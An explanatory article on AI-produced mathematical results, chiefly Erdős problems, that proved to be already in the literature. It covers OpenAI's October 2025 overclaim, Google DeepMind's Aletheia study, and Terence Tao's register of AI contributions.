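# AI discoveries in mathematics and science that turned out to be already published

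## What does it mean to say that an AI discovery was already known?

Since 2019, and more often since 2025, companies and researchers have announced discoveries by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that other people then found in earlier papers, competition archives or databases. The cases come from mathematics and laboratory sciences such as chemistry and biology. Each result was already known in the sense that the prior literature, meaning published work in any field or language, contained it or something from which it follows easily.

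A result also has a provenance, meaning the papers, data, people and model steps it depends on. A result can already be in the literature without depending on it. A system may take an argument from a paper or work out the same argument independently, and the finished text can look the same either way. AI systems have also produced results in 2026 that experts judge to be new. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) singles out the solutions of three famous problems, including the unit distance problem about points in the plane, as a watershed. The question is therefore how to tell copied, rediscovered and new results apart.

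### What a language model retains from its training

Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers collect enormous amounts of text and split it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of such corrections, the model can continue a sentence, a computer program or a proof. Developers then usually train it further on narrower material, such as problems with checkable answers.

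A model's weights keep traces of its training text, but not as documents that anyone could open and read. The model can reproduce a passage word for word if it appears on thousands of web pages, as a famous speech or a textbook proof might. A passage that occurred once or twice tends to leave less, perhaps the idea of an argument or a formula, often without the author's name. Text from after the training cut-off, the date after which no text entered the training data, leaves no trace. Researchers speak of contamination when the training data include test problems, their answers or close variants, because a good score on the test may then reflect recall.

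Many chatbots can search the web while they answer. The software around the model sends a query to a search engine and adds the text of the resulting pages to the model's input, next to the user's question. This doesn't change the model's weights. Unlike recall from the weights, a search can find papers published after the training cut-off, and it normally leaves a record of which pages it returned.

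### Correct, new and important

A mathematical result can be correct, new or important, and showing that it has one of these properties does little to show that it has the others. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The chatbot gives a proof by induction. The claim holds for n = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². The student then asks for a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks the proof and accepts it. This leaves no reasonable doubt that the theorem is correct. But the theorem has been known for more than two thousand years, and the program can't detect this because it only checks that each step follows the rules of logic and doesn't search the published record.

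Something close to this happened with Erdős problem 707, one of the questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and numbered on a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. In a perfect difference set modulo v, the differences between members give every nonzero remainder on division by v exactly once. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in a perfect difference set. He repeated the conjecture in at least 16 papers and offered a thousand dollars for an answer. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample.

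While preparing their paper, they happened upon a 1947 article in which Marshall Hall had given another counterexample, {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4}, three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. Because Hall's article was well known, they wondered whether his example had a flaw. They had ChatGPT write Lean proofs of both counterexamples, and both passed. This confirmed that Hall was right but had no bearing on who came first.

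Importance is even harder to judge from a proof. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system, on the Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. They know of no earlier solution to problem 652, but the answer follows immediately from published results, and they consider some of the system's novel solutions to be at the level of student exercises. They think only expert mathematicians can judge significance, even where a non-mathematician or a proof checker can establish correctness. They also found many proofs that were valid for the problem as worded but missed what Erdős had meant, so judging correctness can also require knowledge of the subject.

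Adamczewski and Bloom describe novelty as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a published solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They add that a small tweak to an old method, which everybody had missed, may solve a famously difficult problem, and that experts can need time to recognise which ideas in a solution are new.

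### How a known result comes to look new

The simplest kind of false discovery is a literature search that someone wrongly announces as a solution. In literature identification, the model finds and cites an existing solution, usually by web search. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Erdős problem 339, where GPT-5 Pro found the published solution on its first attempt, given only a screenshot of the problem's web page. Such finds are useful, but in October 2025 OpenAI staff announced them as solutions to ten Erdős problems.

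In unattributed reproduction, the model gives a published argument from its training data without naming the source, so the user has no reference to follow. Bubeck and colleagues include an account by Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who got an elegant proof about a type of error-correcting code from GPT-5 and then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism".

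A model may also rediscover a published result independently, meaning that it derives the result without having drawn on the published work. Whether a rediscovery is independent depends on how the model arrived at its proof, which cannot be determined from the proof alone. Aletheia's solution of Erdős problem 1089 may be an example. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered the question. Feng and colleagues checked the log of the system's reasoning to make sure that it had not taken the solution directly from the literature, but they concede that the model could have absorbed it during training or through some intermediate source.

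Finally, a result may never have been stated in print and still follow easily from a known theorem about something else. A weaker form of Erdős problem 750 is to find a graph (a network of points and links) that needs infinitely many colours if linked points are to have different colours, and in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. An older paper had shown that in graphs of this type one can keep nearly all of the m points and sort them into two groups, neither with any internal links. The larger group then provides the nearly m/2 unlinked points that the problem requires. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 found the paper and supplied this missing step during the same search. If it had given the argument without mentioning the paper, a reader could easily have thought the result was new.

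### Bloom's database and the word "open"

Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions in print and in letters, many with cash prizes ranging from ten dollars to thousands, but he left no master list. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which problems had solutions and which people had forgotten. In early 2023 he began to collect them for his own use. He put a couple of hundred on a website, using code that ChatGPT wrote, and kept adding more. Bloom chose the most sensible reading where Erdős had been vague. In August 2025 he added a comment function, and a community of professionals and hobbyists formed around it. A year later the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

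AI companies took an interest because the site collected hundreds of short questions of very mixed difficulty, mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done comparatively well. "Listed as open" means only that the keepers of a database know of no solution, but it was easy to treat the open questions as ones no human had solved. Bloom never presented them that way. Under each open problem, Erdős Problems carries a disclaimer that the status reflects the owner's current belief, that there may be literature unknown to him, and that readers should search for themselves before they spend much effort on the problem.

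The label is also partly a matter of convention. In Huschenbeth's discussion thread *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (2026), Bloom explained that the site takes each problem's status from a wiki that others can edit, while he sets the red or green colour by hand. He thought it "somewhat of a matter of taste" whether many problems count as solved, for instance when someone has proved a claim for all large numbers and only a finite computation remains.

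Bubeck and colleagues read "open" in a weak sense, to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. One of the colleagues, Mehtaab Sawhney, worked on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful problem before he came across a 1976 solution under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

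A problem that has been listed as open for fifty years is not necessarily hard, because it may be that nobody tried to solve it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he warns there that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied.

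How much we can infer from calling a problem "open" therefore depends on the problem. An overlooked solution to the unit distance problem would have been astonishing, because specialists had published many papers on it, but one to an obscure question from the middle of a long survey would not be very surprising. A system that works through a whole list will also tend to succeed first on the easy problems, which are the ones somebody is most likely to have settled in passing. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar reason why AI solutions of Erdős problems so often turn out to be redundant, which in their experience very seldom happens with results that human mathematicians publish. They think the AI solutions are too simple to have attracted attention had a person found them. They find it plausible that people also discovered the system's apparently new solutions years ago and never thought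 them worth publishing.

Other lists have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI systems, had to remove a question taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of unsolved problems in group theory, because the answer had already been published.

### Why old solutions are hard to find

The papers and the problems are both scattered. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper full of other questions. Roughly 700 papers cite it, and any of them might contain the answer. Searching for the number 339 doesn't help, because the number comes from Bloom's site and no paper older than the site uses it.

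Differences in vocabulary are a worse obstacle. In Problem 515, Erdős asked whether, for every entire function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. (An entire function is one that a single power series describes on the whole complex plane.) A 1984 paper deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle. The function λ log|f| is subharmonic, and substituting it for F turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ), the expression in Erdős's question. The 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a search for either would miss it. Once they had the paper, Bubeck and colleagues still had to confirm that its definition of "subharmonic" allowed the value minus infinity, which log|f| takes where f is zero.

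Problem 1043 shows two more reasons a published solution can be missed. It concerns a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1 and the region of the plane where |f(z)| is at most 1. The question is whether the region's projection onto some straight line must have length at most 2. In 1961 Pommerenke described a region whose projections are all longer than 2.386, so the answer is no. His solution was a brief comment between two theorems, and the review of his paper in MathSciNet, the standard index of mathematical publications, did not mention it. Most of the work was in an earlier paper of his, in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained for Bubeck and colleagues.

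Language models have made such searches much easier, and mathematicians now also publish negative searches, which are documented literature searches that found no earlier solution. Bloom and Tao have posted several on the site, and Bubeck and colleagues regard them as a "soft certificate" that the literature probably holds no answer. A careful search can still miss an earlier result. Alexeev and Mixon missed Hall's counterexample despite making what they considered a reasonably deep search before they started, and no language model could find it even with heavy prompting that it existed.

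## What happened when OpenAI staff said GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems?

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, by then a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website when he came across problem 339, which seemed too easy to still be open. With such problems in the past, he had usually found after enough searching on Google that somebody had solved them. This time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which replied with a reference. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and the two began looking for other lost solutions.

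### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the first find on X. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) dates his post to 12 October, but Bubeck later gave the date as 11 October. He called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by realizing that it had been solved 20 years ago. Sellke then reported that the larger search, which used thousands of GPT-5 queries, had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open", as well as significant partial progress on eleven others. He gave each problem's number, so readers could look them up on Bloom's site.

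Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated the news. In his version, GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that were "previously unsolved", and it had also got further with eleven more. He described all of them as "open for decades".

To "find" a solution can mean to come across one or to work one out. Sellke's post used the same verb, but it called the problems "listed as open", which described their status on a website, and Bubeck had already said that this was literature search. Weil also used "found", but he called the problems "previously unsolved", which is true only if nobody had solved them. With that wording, "found solutions" could hardly mean anything except that GPT-5 had worked them out.

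The claim that the problems had been "open for decades" was also wrong. The table gives the dates for four of the finds. The entry for problem 750 concerns a weaker form of the question, which Sellke had counted as partial progress.

| Problem | Posed in print | Answer published | Years from the answer to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 339 | 1980 | 2003 | 22 |
| 515 | 1961 | 1984 | 41 |
| 750 (weaker form) | 1969 | 1982 | 43 |
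| 1043 | 1958 | 1961 | 64 |

Problem 1043 was open for about three years. Problems 339 and 515 each stayed open for more than two decades, but both had published answers by 2003.

Bloom replied on 17 October, calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explaining that GPT-5 had found references he didn't know about that solved the problems. A 2026 Smithsonian Magazine article quotes his explanation that "open" only meant he was personally unaware of a paper with a solution. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, also quotes him as saying "No need to describe it as something it's not!" He evidently thought the finds were useful as they were.

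Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that OpenAI's staff had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Yuchen Jin, a cofounder of Hyperbolic Labs, asked for better peer review of claimed AI discoveries in science or mathematics.

Weil deleted his post. Bubeck had also posted a claim that Friday, which about 100,000 people viewed, according to Gary Marcus in *Erdosgate*. Bubeck deleted it the next day, saying that people had misunderstood him. He later wrote a longer explanation, acknowledging that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion". He wrote that his remark about problem 339 had been "tongue-in-cheek", but that he now saw the moment called for a more serious tone. He said he had been excited about how such tools could help researchers find and connect existing knowledge, and that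 the point had never been AI discovering new results on its own.

### How the search worked

Bubeck and colleagues described the search in a November paper. Sawhney and Sellke wrote the section about it, in a chapter on "deep literature search". Weil is one of the paper's fourteen authors.

Sawhney and Sellke used essentially the same prompt for every problem that the site listed as open. It consisted of a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and an instruction to search the internet for a solution, or failing that, partial progress, despite the "open" label. Because the prompt contained no mathematical hints, they could run it on hundreds of problems without studying any of them first. The instruction to disregard the label may have helped. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts who later used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that the model made little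 progress if they said a problem's answer was unknown.

Sawhney and Sellke ran some queries in ChatGPT. For others they used OpenAI's programming interface and internal tools, which let them send many questions in parallel and have GPT-5 filter the replies. They found the references generally accurate and easy to check by hand. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely reported finding a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. They think that, apart from the automation, anyone could have obtained similar results for a given problem in ChatGPT. Some visitors to Bloom's site were already trying.

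The database grew from 1,103 problems in mid-October, by Sherwood News's count, to 1,105 on 31 October, when Bubeck and colleagues counted 685 that the site listed as open. Ten full solutions therefore amount to about one in seventy of the problems then listed as open. The search probably missed some published solutions, which would make the true share higher. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran the Gemini model on 700 problems that the site still listed as open and found forgotten solutions to nine.

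### Why people had missed the solutions

A mathematician who suspects that a result is already in print usually follows references from paper to paper, or tries to guess the phrase an earlier author would have used. Bubeck and colleagues write that with GPT-5, one can paste in the statement of the result instead of guessing. The finds they describe in detail show the difficulties the usual methods faced.

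Problem 339 is about additive bases. A set A of whole numbers is a basis of order r if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r members of A. For example, the square numbers are a basis of order 4, since every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Erdős and Graham asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members of A must have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the numbers from 1 to N for every large N. They also asked a similar question about sets that are not bases. *Problem #339*, a copy of the database entry, credits Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne with proving that the answer to both questions is yes.

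This solution was hard to find only because it was in one of the hundreds of papers that cite Erdős and Graham's long list of questions, and nobody had connected it with the entry on Bloom's site. Visitors to the site had been discussing how to solve the problem before GPT-5 found the reference.

For problem 515, the main obstacle was vocabulary. Erdős asked whether every entire function except polynomials has a single path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. Such a path is easy to find for some functions, such as f(z) = e^z. The positive real axis works because |f| equals e^x there, and the integral of e^(−λx) from zero to infinity is 1/λ. The imaginary axis does not work because |f| equals 1 everywhere on it, so the integral is infinite.

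The 1984 paper that settles the question proves a more general theorem in the language of subharmonic functions. The integral itself would have been difficult to search for because it is a formula rather than a phrase. GPT-5 found the paper and pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that clarify its definition of "subharmonic". It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection with Erdős's problem on page 27. At least some specialists in complex analysis therefore knew that the problem was solved, but Bloom's database did not yet include the solution.

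None of the papers GPT-5 found stated the answer to the weaker form of problem 750. Erdős wanted at least (1/2 − ε)m mutually unlinked points among any m, for any small positive number ε. The theorem in the 1982 paper lets one keep (1 − ε)m of the points and split them into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 had to add that the larger group is what Erdős asked for. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.02, for instance, one keeps 980 points and the larger group has at least 490, which is more than the 480 required.

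A mathematician with the right theorem at hand would see this step at once. But a search engine that matches words would be unlikely to return a paper about splitting graphs in two for a query about unlinked points. Nobody had prompted GPT-5 to supply the step, and Bubeck and colleagues believe it came from the model's own reasoning.

Problem 1043 concerns the projections, or "shadows", of regions where a polynomial f satisfies |f(z)| ≤ 1, and its answer was hidden in Pommerenke's side remark. For f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1, whose shadow on every line has length 2. The question is whether another polynomial's region can have a shadow longer than 2 on every line. The problem appeared in 1958 in a paper with fifteen others, several of which Pommerenke solved in a 1961 paper.

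Pommerenke solved this problem in a single sentence. He got the region he needed by applying his approximation theorem to the "5-Stern" (German for "five-star"), a shape from his earlier German paper, published in 1959. He referred to the published question only in a parenthesis, where he told the reader to compare "Problem 10a" in the 1958 list. He then went straight on to a theorem in the other direction, which shows that every such region has a shadow shorter than 3.30 on some line. Sawhney and Sellke verified the proof themselves, using GPT-5's translation of the 1959 paper.

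### A misprint and a new theorem

The count of partial results differs slightly between the October posts and the November paper. Sellke listed eleven problems with partial progress, including number 1041. Bubeck and colleagues list ten and put 1041 in a category of its own, because GPT-5 had helped to correct a misprint in the problem's statement. That correction is useful for a database but is hardly progress on a problem that had been "open for decades". Scientific American still gave the figure as eleven in 2026. Some of the remaining entries also concern corrections to the record. For problem 827, Sellke noted that Erdős's paper contained an error, which Martínez and Roldán-Pensado had since explained and fixed.

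The paper also reports a solution to Problem 848 that nobody had found in the literature. The problem was not in either list of October finds, and Bubeck and colleagues say it was "genuinely open" before their work. A whole number is squarefree if no prime's square divides it, so 30 is squarefree and 18, which is 2 × 3², is not. Erdős asked how large a set A of numbers from 1 to N can be if ab + 1 is never squarefree for any a and b in A, including when a = b. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 form such a set, because ab + 1 then leaves the same remainder as 7² + 1 = 50 and so is divisible by 25, or 5². These numbers make up 4 percent of all whole numbers, and Erdős wanted to know whether any other set can be larger when N is large.

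Commenters on Bloom's site had started on the proof. Wouter van Doorn had observed that in the case a = b, a² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime. This is true of only about 10.5 percent of numbers, so A can't contain a larger share than that. Sawhney based his prompt to GPT-5 Pro on a comment by Stijn Cambie, who had suggested a more careful way of counting. The paper also credits comments by a third person, Weisenberg.

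After about 21 minutes the model proposed the main new idea, which is to consider how one unusual member of A restricts the others. A number a leaves remainder 7 or 18 on division by 25 whenever 25 divides a² + 1. Suppose A contains a number b with neither remainder. If a leaves remainder 7 or 18, then 25 doesn't divide ab + 1, so the square of another prime must. This happens for at most about 37 percent of such a, so these members make up no more than 2.9 percent of all numbers. Members with other remainders add at most 2.5 percent, since for them the square of 13 or a larger prime must divide a² + 1. The total is less than 5.5 percent, about half the earlier bound.

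If b is even, ab + 1 is odd, so 4 can't divide it, and the bound falls below 3.8 percent. A set of maximal size therefore contains no even number of this unusual kind. GPT-5 also tried to complete the proof but made numerous errors. Sawhney and Sellke finished it by working through the remaining cases, and they describe the result as a key step by GPT-5 "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". The proof applies only when N is sufficiently large, as Erdős's question allows.

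### Overclaiming and a real advance

Many commentators saw the episode as hype. Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, argued that such an extraordinary claim should have been vetted closely, and he didn't believe Bubeck's explanation that people had misunderstood him. It reminded him of 2019, when OpenAI said its robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube, a claim he had also found misleading. The Decoder noted that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

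The order of the posts supports this criticism, because OpenAI staff had accurately described the work as literature search before Weil announced it as something much bigger. Those earlier posts are also some evidence against a plan to deceive, since they were public and gave the problem numbers. The posts don't show whether Weil misunderstood his colleagues or worded his claim carelessly, but the claim was false either way.

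GPT-5 had named the papers it found, so Sawhney and Sellke could check them and Bloom could add them to his site. The false claim of originality came from Weil's post. Some critics nevertheless wrongly described what the model had done as copying without attribution. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", and Landymore compared it to copying someone else's homework.

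The search itself was a real advance. Bloom's correction is good evidence of this, because he is an expert in the field and confirmed that GPT-5 had found solutions he didn't know about. The Decoder reports that Tao also sees the most immediate value of AI for mathematics in speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, rather than in solving the hardest open problems. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, writes in a separate section of the November paper that when he suspects an observation of his is already in the literature, a language model can often help him find it. He considers GPT-5 significantly better at this than GPT-4, and says that it rarely invents references and that even the invented ones can point to useful real papers.

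Later changes to the database also support this. Quanta Magazine reports that the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or between five and six a month. Scientific American reports that AI tools then helped to move about 100 problems to "solved" between October and the following February, or more than twenty a month, mostly through literature search. GPT-5 doesn't account for the whole increase, because the site had added a comment function in August and many more people were now working through the list. Some of the later changes also came from new proofs.

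It is less clear how much better GPT-5 was than other ways of searching. Bubeck called it "superhuman", but he and his colleagues didn't compare it with specialists or an ordinary search engine on the same problems. Sawhney had found several such references with Google in earlier years, given enough time. Few people had searched hard for most of these solutions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most Erdős problems have no broader implications, and that a solution to an obscure one often goes unnoticed. But he thinks it is a mistake to call language models "just a search engine", because once or twice a model had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

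When OpenAI announced the paper in November, it listed "powerful literature review" separately from "novel proofs of unsolved propositions", a distinction that Weil's post had blurred.

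## How often do AI solutions to problems listed as open turn out to be in the literature?

AI solutions to problems listed as open turn out to be in the literature often enough that none should be credited as new without a literature search. In a Google DeepMind study of 700 Erdős problems, nine of the thirteen problems that the system addressed already had answers in the literature. In a community register that Terence Tao began, people later found comparable earlier work for 24 of 81 AI solutions, or about 30 percent. The two figures count different things, and neither measures how often AI systems repeat known mathematics in general.

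### From 700 problems to thirteen

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks each proposed proof, written in ordinary language, for mistakes. The verifier marked 212 responses as potentially correct.

A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then went through the 212 responses. They aimed to discard wrong answers quickly, even if some judgments were rough, and kept 27. The team's specialists examined those closely and consulted outside experts when they were sure that a proof was correct but unsure whether it was new. The final grading covered nearly all the responses that had passed the verifier.

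| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Responses that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Responses that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed to the intended question | 13 |
| No earlier solution known | 4 |

The twelve ungraded responses were ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended. People graded the other 200, all of which the AI verifier had passed, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask, often something trivial, which presumably explains why there were more technically correct solutions than places on the shortlist. The remaining 13 were useful answers, 6.5 percent of the graded responses and less than 2 percent of the problems.

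Mathematicians sometimes disagreed even about whether a solution was correct. Four of five accepted Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, but the fifth thought one step, which appealed to "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough. They could not agree, so the paper uses a proof from another run.

The longest and hardest step was checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. At one point the team counted nine novel solutions, but within about two months more than half of these were no longer considered new. The count fell as the team searched further, again when they showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Feng and colleagues attribute all these reductions to problems with the literature rather than mathematical errors.

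### What the thirteen solutions were

Feng and colleagues sort the thirteen problems into four classes.

| Class | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Novel solution | 652*, 1051 | 2 |
| Novel solution to part of a problem | 654, 1040 | 2 |
| Independent rediscovery | 397*, 659*, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Literature identification | 333*, 591*, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

An asterisk means that someone else independently solved the problem after the team first evaluated Aletheia's answer but before the paper came out. It doesn't indicate whether an older solution exists. Problem 652 has an asterisk and still counts as novel, and problem 1089 has none even though an answer was in print in 1981.

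The novel solutions are modest. In problem 654, Erdős considered n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, and asked whether some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on a vertical axis and half on a horizontal one, in pairs symmetric about the crossing. Each point on one axis is equally far from both members of any pair on the other, so the n/2 points on the other axis give only n/4 distances, and the total stays below 3n/4. This settles the question as Bloom's site stated it, but Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong, so the problem counts as only partly solved.

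A published theorem about how often points can lie on curves settles problem 652. Aletheia cited the theorem with the wrong exponents and a reference that nobody could find, and the team substituted the correct version from a 1998 paper by János Pach and Micha Sharir. GPT-5.2 Pro later got the same answer from a 2021 theorem. Counting problem 652 as already known because of these theorems would raise the total from nine of thirteen to ten. The team considered only problem 1051, about when a certain infinite sum is irrational, to be slightly non-trivial and of some wider interest. Aletheia's solution to that problem led to a more general theorem and a research paper.

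Finding a solution in the literature sometimes took little more than reading the reference. For problem 705, Aletheia cited Paul O'Donnell's work from around 2000, which gives the answer directly. A published paper settles one of the two parts of problem 1105, and Bloom's page already pointed to an unpublished paper that settles the other. Aletheia cited both papers but invented publication details for the unpublished one.

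The literature can also contain most, but not all, of a solution. In problem 659, Erdős asked for a set of n points with unusually few distinct distances overall, in which any four points still determine at least three. The team found essentially the same construction in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, who credited the argument to himself and Ben Lund. But Sheffer's post did not rule out one arrangement of four points, a trapezoid whose longer base is as long as its diagonals. Problem 659 could be called a rediscovery or a completion of earlier work, depending on how much weight one gives to that missing case.

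### Problem 935 and the revised count

The first version of the study, from January 2026, reported five novel solutions and eight that were already in the literature. The version of 5 February changed these counts to four and nine, because problem 935 had been reclassified as already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives the earlier figures.

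The problem concerns the "powerful part" of a number, the part made up of primes that divide it at least twice. The powerful part of 72 (2³ × 3²) is 72, and the powerful part of 10 is 1. Erdős asked, among other things, whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can be arbitrarily many times larger than n². Aletheia started from the infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers n and n + 1 that each equal their own powerful part, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. The product of such a pair already exceeds n². Aletheia then showed that one can choose the pair so that n + 2 is divisible by the square of a prime as large as one likes.

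Soon after the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that the question is almost identical to one in problem 367, and that he had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025. The team checked Aletheia's logs and found that it had not opened the page. Van Doorn had also posted his comment after the underlying model's training cut-off, so the model could not have learned it in training. This evidence of independence is stronger than for most rediscoveries, but it rules out only that comment as the source. Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and about as hard as an exercise for graduate students, so the model had probably seen the ideas behind it elsewhere.

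### Was problem 1089 derived or looked up?

Aletheia produced its proof for problem 1089 before human experts on the team found the answer in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai. Some accounts wrongly say that Aletheia found the answer in that paper. The Bannais seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

Erdős asked how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances among them, and in particular how this number grows with d. Aletheia's answer is that it grows like d^(n−1)/(n − 1)!. For n = 2, d + 1 points can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane or a regular tetrahedron in space, but d + 2 points cannot. The number is therefore d + 2, which grows like d.

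In the general case, s stands for n − 1. Aletheia took every list of d + 1 digits with exactly s ones and the rest zeros, and treated each list as the coordinates of a point. The distance between two points depends only on how many ones they have in the same places, so there are at most s distances. The number of points is the binomial coefficient "d + 1 choose s", and they all lie in a d-dimensional slice of the larger space. For d = 3 and s = 2, they are the six corners of an octahedron. A theorem that the Bannais published with Dennis Stanton in 1983 shows that no set in d dimensions with only s distances can have more than "d + s choose s" points. When d is large, both binomial coefficients are close to d^s/s!, which gives the answer.

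Aletheia openly cited the 1983 paper and mentioned it many times in its reasoning. That paper is the sequel to the 1981 paper and has a nearly identical title. Because the logs contain no sign that Aletheia opened the earlier paper, the team classified the solution as an independent rediscovery, but they also think it was very likely "subconscious plagiarism". For some solutions in this category, the evidence is too weak to establish that the rediscovery was independent.

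### Tao's register

Tao's register, a wiki updated by volunteers, covers all AI systems. Jiang and colleagues give its counts up to 30 June 2026. It listed 57 problems with an AI solution and no comparable earlier literature. For another 24, someone identified comparable literature after the AI solution, and for another 37, the AI had built on literature that people already knew about.

AI solutions to 81 problems (the 57 plus the 24) seemed new when they appeared, but 24 of them, or 29.6 percent, later turned out to have a precedent. Adding the 37 solutions that built on known literature to the total lowers the share to about 20 percent.

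The DeepMind figure of nine in thirteen looks much worse than 30 percent, but five of those nine were literature identification, in which the system cited the earlier solution itself. The fairest comparison leaves those five out and counts only the eight problems for which Aletheia produced its own argument, four of which turned out to have precedents. With so few problems, four in eight is compatible with 30 percent. The DeepMind team also searched the literature for each problem more thoroughly than volunteers can for every entry. And by June, newer models may have been solving harder problems, which are less likely to have a forgotten solution.

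The 30 percent figure is not a true rate. The register doesn't count attempts. People add an entry when a model has produced something worth reporting, and a user who finds the old paper before announcing anything may never report the solution as the model's own. The entries also include partial results, and a small observation about one part of a problem counts as much as a complete proof.

The share could also rise without any new AI solutions if readers find precedents for some of the 57 problems that had no known comparable literature at the end of June. Some of those solutions were only weeks old at that point. Precedents for ten of them would raise the share to 34 of 81, or 42 percent. Comparable literature can include an earlier proof of the same statement by another method, so some of the 24 solutions may contain original arguments.

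Larger counts need even more caution. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantive use of AI, has 717 records of named open problems. One record lists the outcome for the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem as "proved". Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 that 2ⁿ − 7 is a perfect square only when n is 3, 4, 5, 7 or 15, and Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948. Another record is for Erdős's primitive set conjecture, problem 164, which Jared Lichtman proved in 2022. A paper from 2026 can formalise these theorems or prove them in a new way, but it can't settle them for the first time. The total of 717 therefore measures how widely mathematicians use AI, not how many open problems it has solved.

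### Four degrees of overlap

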